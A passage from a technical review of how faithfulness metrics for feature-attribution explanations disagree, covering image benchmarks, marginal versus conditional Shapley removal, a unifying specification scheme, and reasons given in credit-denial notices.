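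They compare each image to an examiner who ranks the explanation methods, and the metric to the marking scheme. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images with four methods, including Gradient × Input and a fast version of SHAP. As a control, they added an edge detector, which does not use the network. They scored the heat maps with AOPC, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels from either end of the ranking. They also used 100 random pixels to calculate the correlation between a pixel's score and the effect of removing that pixel alone. They ran each test with two replacements for the removed pixels, the mean colour and random colours.

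To find out how consistently the images ranked the methods, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for AOPC with the mean colour and the most important pixels removed first. Excluding the edge detector, which was ranked more consistently than the real methods, lowered this value to 0.37. The single-pixel correlation never exceeded 0.18.

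A low alpha is less of a problem when comparing methods by their average scores than when comparing them on single images. If one method beats another on 60% of images, alpha is only about 0.04, yet over 10,000 images a lead of that size is very unlikely to be chance. The low alpha matters mainly to someone who wants to know which method best explains a particular image. Even then, the metric may be right, since different methods may really work better on different images.

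### Correlations between metrics

Tomsett and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between pairs of metrics across the images, separately for each method.

| Metrics compared | Gradient size | Gradient × Input | SHAP | Deep Taylor decomposition | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, most important first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, least important first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
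| AOPC, most important first and least important first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AOPC, most important first, with random colours and with the mean colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A low AOPC is better when the test removes the least important pixels first, so the negative correlations in the table, which Tomsett and colleagues count as disagreement, are weak evidence of agreement. The positive correlations between the two versions of AOPC mean that explanations tended to do well on one version for the images where they did badly on the other. A likely reason is that some predictions fall quickly whichever pixels the test removes.

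The order of the methods' average scores also reversed when the least important pixels were removed first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition then did best, and Gradient × Input did worst. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an edge detector gives low scores to large blocks of one colour, and overwriting such blocks with the mean colour removes little information. A method with negative scores has a different problem, because the test begins with pixels that count against the class. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise its output on them. The edge detector's success is a more serious objection to the test than the low correlations, because its map is made without the network.

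Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, extended the comparison to 17 explanation methods and eight image datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Their metrics included deletion, insertion, Sensitivity-n, infidelity and impact coverage. Impact coverage adds a patch designed to change the network's prediction, rather than removing part of the image, and measures how far the highest-scoring pixels overlap with the patch. Correlations between metrics were mostly low.

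Results on one dataset often did not hold on another. Under most metrics, DeepSHAP, the version of SHAP that Tomsett and colleagues had used, scored better than DeepLIFT, which takes less compute, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images. On MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better than DeepSHAP on most images under almost every metric. No single metric that tests faithfulness by removing features ranked the methods most consistently on every dataset.

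Versions of the same metric that used different replacements correlated much more strongly. The table shows the ImageNet results when the most important features were removed or inserted first.

| Metric | Mean colour and blur | Mean colour and random values | Blur and random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Insertion | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Region-by-region removal (IROF) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

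Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the different replacements give largely redundant information, and they advise evaluators to choose one instead of testing many. Replacements can be redundant in this sense and still reverse the ranking of methods, as a new replacement did in the benchmarks, because these correlations compare scores across images, not across methods. Suppose method A has deletion scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three images with the mean colour, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 with blur. Method B has the same two sets of scores, but swapped between the replacements. The correlation between replacements is 1 for each method, yet A scores better on every image with the mean colour and B scores better on every image with blur.

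Similarly, in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, the correlations between the two replacements ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, but the best method changed from Gradient × Input with the mean colour to SHAP with random colours. A high correlation across images is therefore not a good reason to test only one replacement.

### Noise, error or a different question

Low agreement between metrics can come from noise. If two metrics measure the same quantity, but independent noise makes up half the variance of each, their correlation is only 0.5. More sampling would raise the correlation. Gevaert and colleagues repeated Sensitivity-n 100 times on the same images and found that, for large photographs, much of the variation in its scores came from the random choice of pixels. Removing random segments instead of random pixels made the scores steadier.

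But sampling noise cannot explain every disagreement. A deletion test with a constant replacement gives the same result each time, so repeating the tests will not resolve a disagreement between black and grey. The two tests may measure the same quantity with different systematic errors, for example because the network reacts to black squares. Or they may measure different quantities, as in the linear model where one feature matters more relative to zero and the other more relative to the mean.

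Reliability statistics can't distinguish between these last two possibilities. Gevaert and colleagues recommend a pilot study to find metrics that have a high alpha and correlate little with each other. But a metric that only rewarded smooth heat maps would probably rank methods similarly on every image, and it would pass the pilot. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) likewise calls reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity.

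### True to the model or true to the data

The longest-running dispute about targets concerns marginal and conditional removal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal on causal grounds. They treat the model as a device whose inputs cause its output. To measure the effect of an input, we set it by hand and watch the output. Typing a new glucose level into a patient's record does not change the BMI in the record, however closely the two are related in the body. The other inputs therefore keep their usual distribution:

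E[ f | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_absent) ],

where "do" marks values set from outside. The right-hand side is marginal removal. The argument needs no knowledge of what causes what in the patient, because it concerns only the step from the record to the prediction. Because conditional removal can credit a feature the model ignores, like the pounds column in the earlier table, Janzing and colleagues see attempts to estimate conditional averages more accurately as improving the wrong quantity.

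Supporters of conditional removal object that marginal removal creates impossible records, such as one in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) that combines "never married" with "husband". They think a model's behavior on such records should not affect the explanation of a real prediction.

Such quirks can also be deliberate. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work in which a model relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic records. The researchers changed the model's behaviour only on unrealistic records, and its marginal Shapley values for the sensitive feature were then zero. Those values correctly described the function on the inputs used to compute them, but would mislead an auditor who wanted to know how the model treats real people.

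Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. Marginal values are "true to the model" because a feature the model ignores gets no credit, while conditional values are "true to the data" because related features share credit. They support each half of the argument with an experiment.

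For the first, they trained a logistic regression model to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, set up to ten of them to the mean in that order, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The marginal ranking lowered the log odds much faster. This is a deletion test with mean replacement, and in a linear model marginal removal scores each feature by exactly the effect of setting it to its mean. The marginal ranking was therefore almost certain to do better, so this is another case where an explanation has an advantage because it and the metric remove features in the same way. The result is still relevant to an applicant who can change one entry without affecting the others.

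The second experiment has a more independent check, because the features that matter are known. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one feature from a correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did. But marginal values did about as well when computed for an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. Even someone interested in the data may therefore do better to change the model than the removal strategy.

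A third position uses knowledge of causal relationships outside the model. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), setting one feature also changes the features it causes. The result equals the marginal Shapley values if two features are correlated only because they share a cause, and the conditional Shapley values if each influences the other.

Researchers have not settled whether to use marginal or conditional removal. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software default to marginal removal, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. In the user study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found explanations clearest when the value of each absent feature was drawn separately from its own distribution, which creates the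 most unrealistic records. Clarity is a reason to prefer an explanation, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Two correlated features

A small example shows how the dispute affects the metrics. The model f = a ignores the feature b. The two features are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The input is a = b = 1.

If only b is known, marginal removal averages a over its usual distribution, so v({b}) = 0. Conditional removal averages a over its distribution given b, so v({b}) = 0.9. The conditional Shapley value of b is 0.45, the average of its contributions when it enters first (0.9) and second (0).

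| Removal | v(∅) | v({a}) | v({b}) | v({a, b}) | Shapley values of a and b | Insertion AUC, a first | Insertion AUC, b first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Ranking the unused feature first gives the insertion curve 0, 0, 1 under marginal removal, which lowers the insertion score by 0.50. Under conditional removal the curve is 0, 0.9, 1, and the score drops by only 0.05. If the two features have correlation ρ, the drop under conditional removal is (1 − ρ)/2, which is zero when they are copies of each other.

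Both sets of Shapley values rank a first, so insertion gives them the same score whichever removal strategy it uses. The mean squared difference between each feature's score and the effect of removing that feature alone does separate them, because it depends on the sizes of the scores. This error is lower for the Shapley values that use the same removal strategy as the metric. With marginal removal, the effects are 1 and 0, and the error is 0 for the marginal values and about 0.20 for the conditional ones. With conditional removal, the effects are 0.1 and 0, and the error is about 0.41 for the marginal values and 0.20 for the conditional ones.

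The rankings can differ too. If b is 1.3 instead of 1, then v({b}) is 1.17 under conditional removal. The conditional Shapley values become 0.415 for a and 0.585 for b, and ranking b first gives the better conditional insertion AUC, 0.835 compared with 0.75. Among cases with a = 1, b is large enough to cause this reversal in nearly a third. Ranking b first is wrong for a developer looking for the column that the code uses, but right for someone who can observe only one feature and wants to know which one points to the higher output.

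### A metric as comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Removal is only one of the choices on which metrics differ. Shanklin and colleagues write a metric as

Faith(e) = A [ ℓ(ω) ], for comparisons ω drawn from a distribution ν.

Here e is the explanation. Each comparison ω pairs the original input with an altered one. The assessment rule ℓ determines which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation rule A combines the assessments into one number. The comparisons and the two rules together make up what the paper calls a faithfulness specification.

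| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted drop, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size replaced | The actual drop, paired with the sum of the scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale removed | Size of the drop | Mean |
| AOPC | The top k features removed, for several k | Size of the drop | Mean |
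| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Size of the drop, with a minus sign | Mean |

In this form, comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in their comparisons, while infidelity and faithfulness correlation also differ in the other two parts.

Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four features to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other's rankings. Each feature equals 1, removed features are set to 0, and the model outputs 20 on the full input. Infidelity here uses the changes from removing one feature at a time, which lower the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 for features 1 to 4 respectively. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two highest-scoring features. The output is 1 when only features 1 and 2 are kept, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

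| Scores of the four features | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric gives its best score to a different explanation. Removing feature 1 or 2 alone lowers the output more than removing any other single feature, but these two features raise the output very little without the others. Adding a feature never lowers the output in this example. Noise can't explain the result because the example involves no sampling, and differences in how features are removed can't explain it because all three metrics use the same replacement.

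Shanklin and colleagues conclude from such cases that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves some details open. Everyone agrees that an explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of two words doesn't show whether the prediction needs those words or whether they are enough to produce it. On this view, metrics disagree because researchers fill in those details differently.

Their argument that the disagreement isn't measurement error is weaker. They note that the scheme reproduces each metric exactly, so the differences come from the metrics' definitions. But the scheme would also reproduce a badly designed metric exactly. Deletion with black patches and deletion with blur use different comparisons, and we can't tell from the scheme whether they have different targets or are imperfect measures of the same one. Shanklin and colleagues accept that differences due to the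 choice of reference may reflect either different targets or measurement error.

Shanklin and colleagues' scheme complements Covert and colleagues' framework, which consists of three choices of removal strategy, model behaviour and summary technique. Covert and colleagues' framework is better for detecting that a metric and an explanation share a removal strategy, because its value function separates which features are absent from what replaces them, while Shanklin and colleagues' comparisons combine the two. However, it has no counterpart to the newer scheme's assessment rule, because it describes how to produce scores, not what would make them right. The newer scheme also covers metrics that add noise to a feature without fully removing it, but it leaves out ROAR and other metrics that retrain the model.

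### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to the notice that lenders in the United States must by law send to applicants they refuse credit. The notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored, but the notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

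Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by grouping related features into factors, such as credit history, and using Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among those factors. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to picking the notice that scores best on a form of faithfulness correlation. That metric replaces groups of factors with the reference values and correlates the resulting fall in the log odds of default with the fraction of the notice's factors in each group.

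They then check which parts of this metric the purpose of the notice supports. That purpose gives fairly clear guidance on the reference. The notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should help the applicant qualify. One method in the official interpretation compares applicants with those who only just passed. These points favour a reference near the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, although its published illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of each feature.

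The choice of comparison profile can change the main reason given for denying an applicant. Suppose an applicant falls short of a barely approved profile by 10 points on credit history and 5 on debt, but falls short of a very strong profile by 15 points on credit history and 40 on debt. Credit history is the main reason in the first comparison, and debt is the main reason in the second.

An explanation's purpose gives less guidance on how to treat interactions between features. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log odds of default by 4, but only together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so each gets 2, and a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would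 lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank this notice differently. Missed payments and inquiries alone account for 5.5 of the total of 9.5, more than any other pair, so the notice scores best on sufficiency. Missed payments and one of the interacting factors score higher on comprehensiveness, because correcting both would lower the log odds by 7 instead of 5.5. That pair would be more useful to an applicant who can fix two things.

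Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each alone does not always work either. When two factors each trigger the same penalty, as with max(x₁, x₂) earlier, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would leave out both. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat interactions.

### Could one metric serve every purpose?

The case for using a single metric is that much of the disagreement between metrics is measurement error. Networks react to the black squares that cover deleted pixels, retrained models learn from the shapes of the masks, and small samples add noise. Better-designed metrics can reduce the disagreement, as symmetric relevance gain did in its first benchmark.

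One metric would be enough for an additive model with agreed replacement values, because scores equal to the features' separate effects are the best explanation on infidelity, sufficiency, comprehensiveness, insertion and deletion. If the features are also independent, the choice between marginal and conditional removal makes no difference. The choice of metric matters less as a model and its data come closer to these conditions.

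Outside those cases, better measurement is not enough to make the metrics agree, because they still disagree in the four-feature model and in f = a, where we know the function exactly. Combining metrics produces a single winner but hides the choice between them in the weights. In the four-feature example, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency favours the rationale with features 3 and 4, but features 2 and 3 would win if sufficiency counted more than four times as much, and nothing in the model determines that weight.

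Shanklin and colleagues are therefore right that someone has to decide what the explanation is for, but the credit notices show that a purpose may not determine the whole metric. Having a purpose also doesn't justify poor measurement. If a hospital wants to know which parts of a scan a model relied on, experiments are needed to find out whether black patches distort the answer.

Choosing a metric by its purpose also carries a risk, because it gives the evaluator another setting to adjust. A lender that had already seen the candidate notices could choose between sufficiency and comprehensiveness so as to leave out an awkward reason, much as Wickstrøm and colleagues could choose settings to favour an attribution method. To prevent this, the lender would have to commit to a purpose, a reference and a treatment of interactions before scoring any notices.
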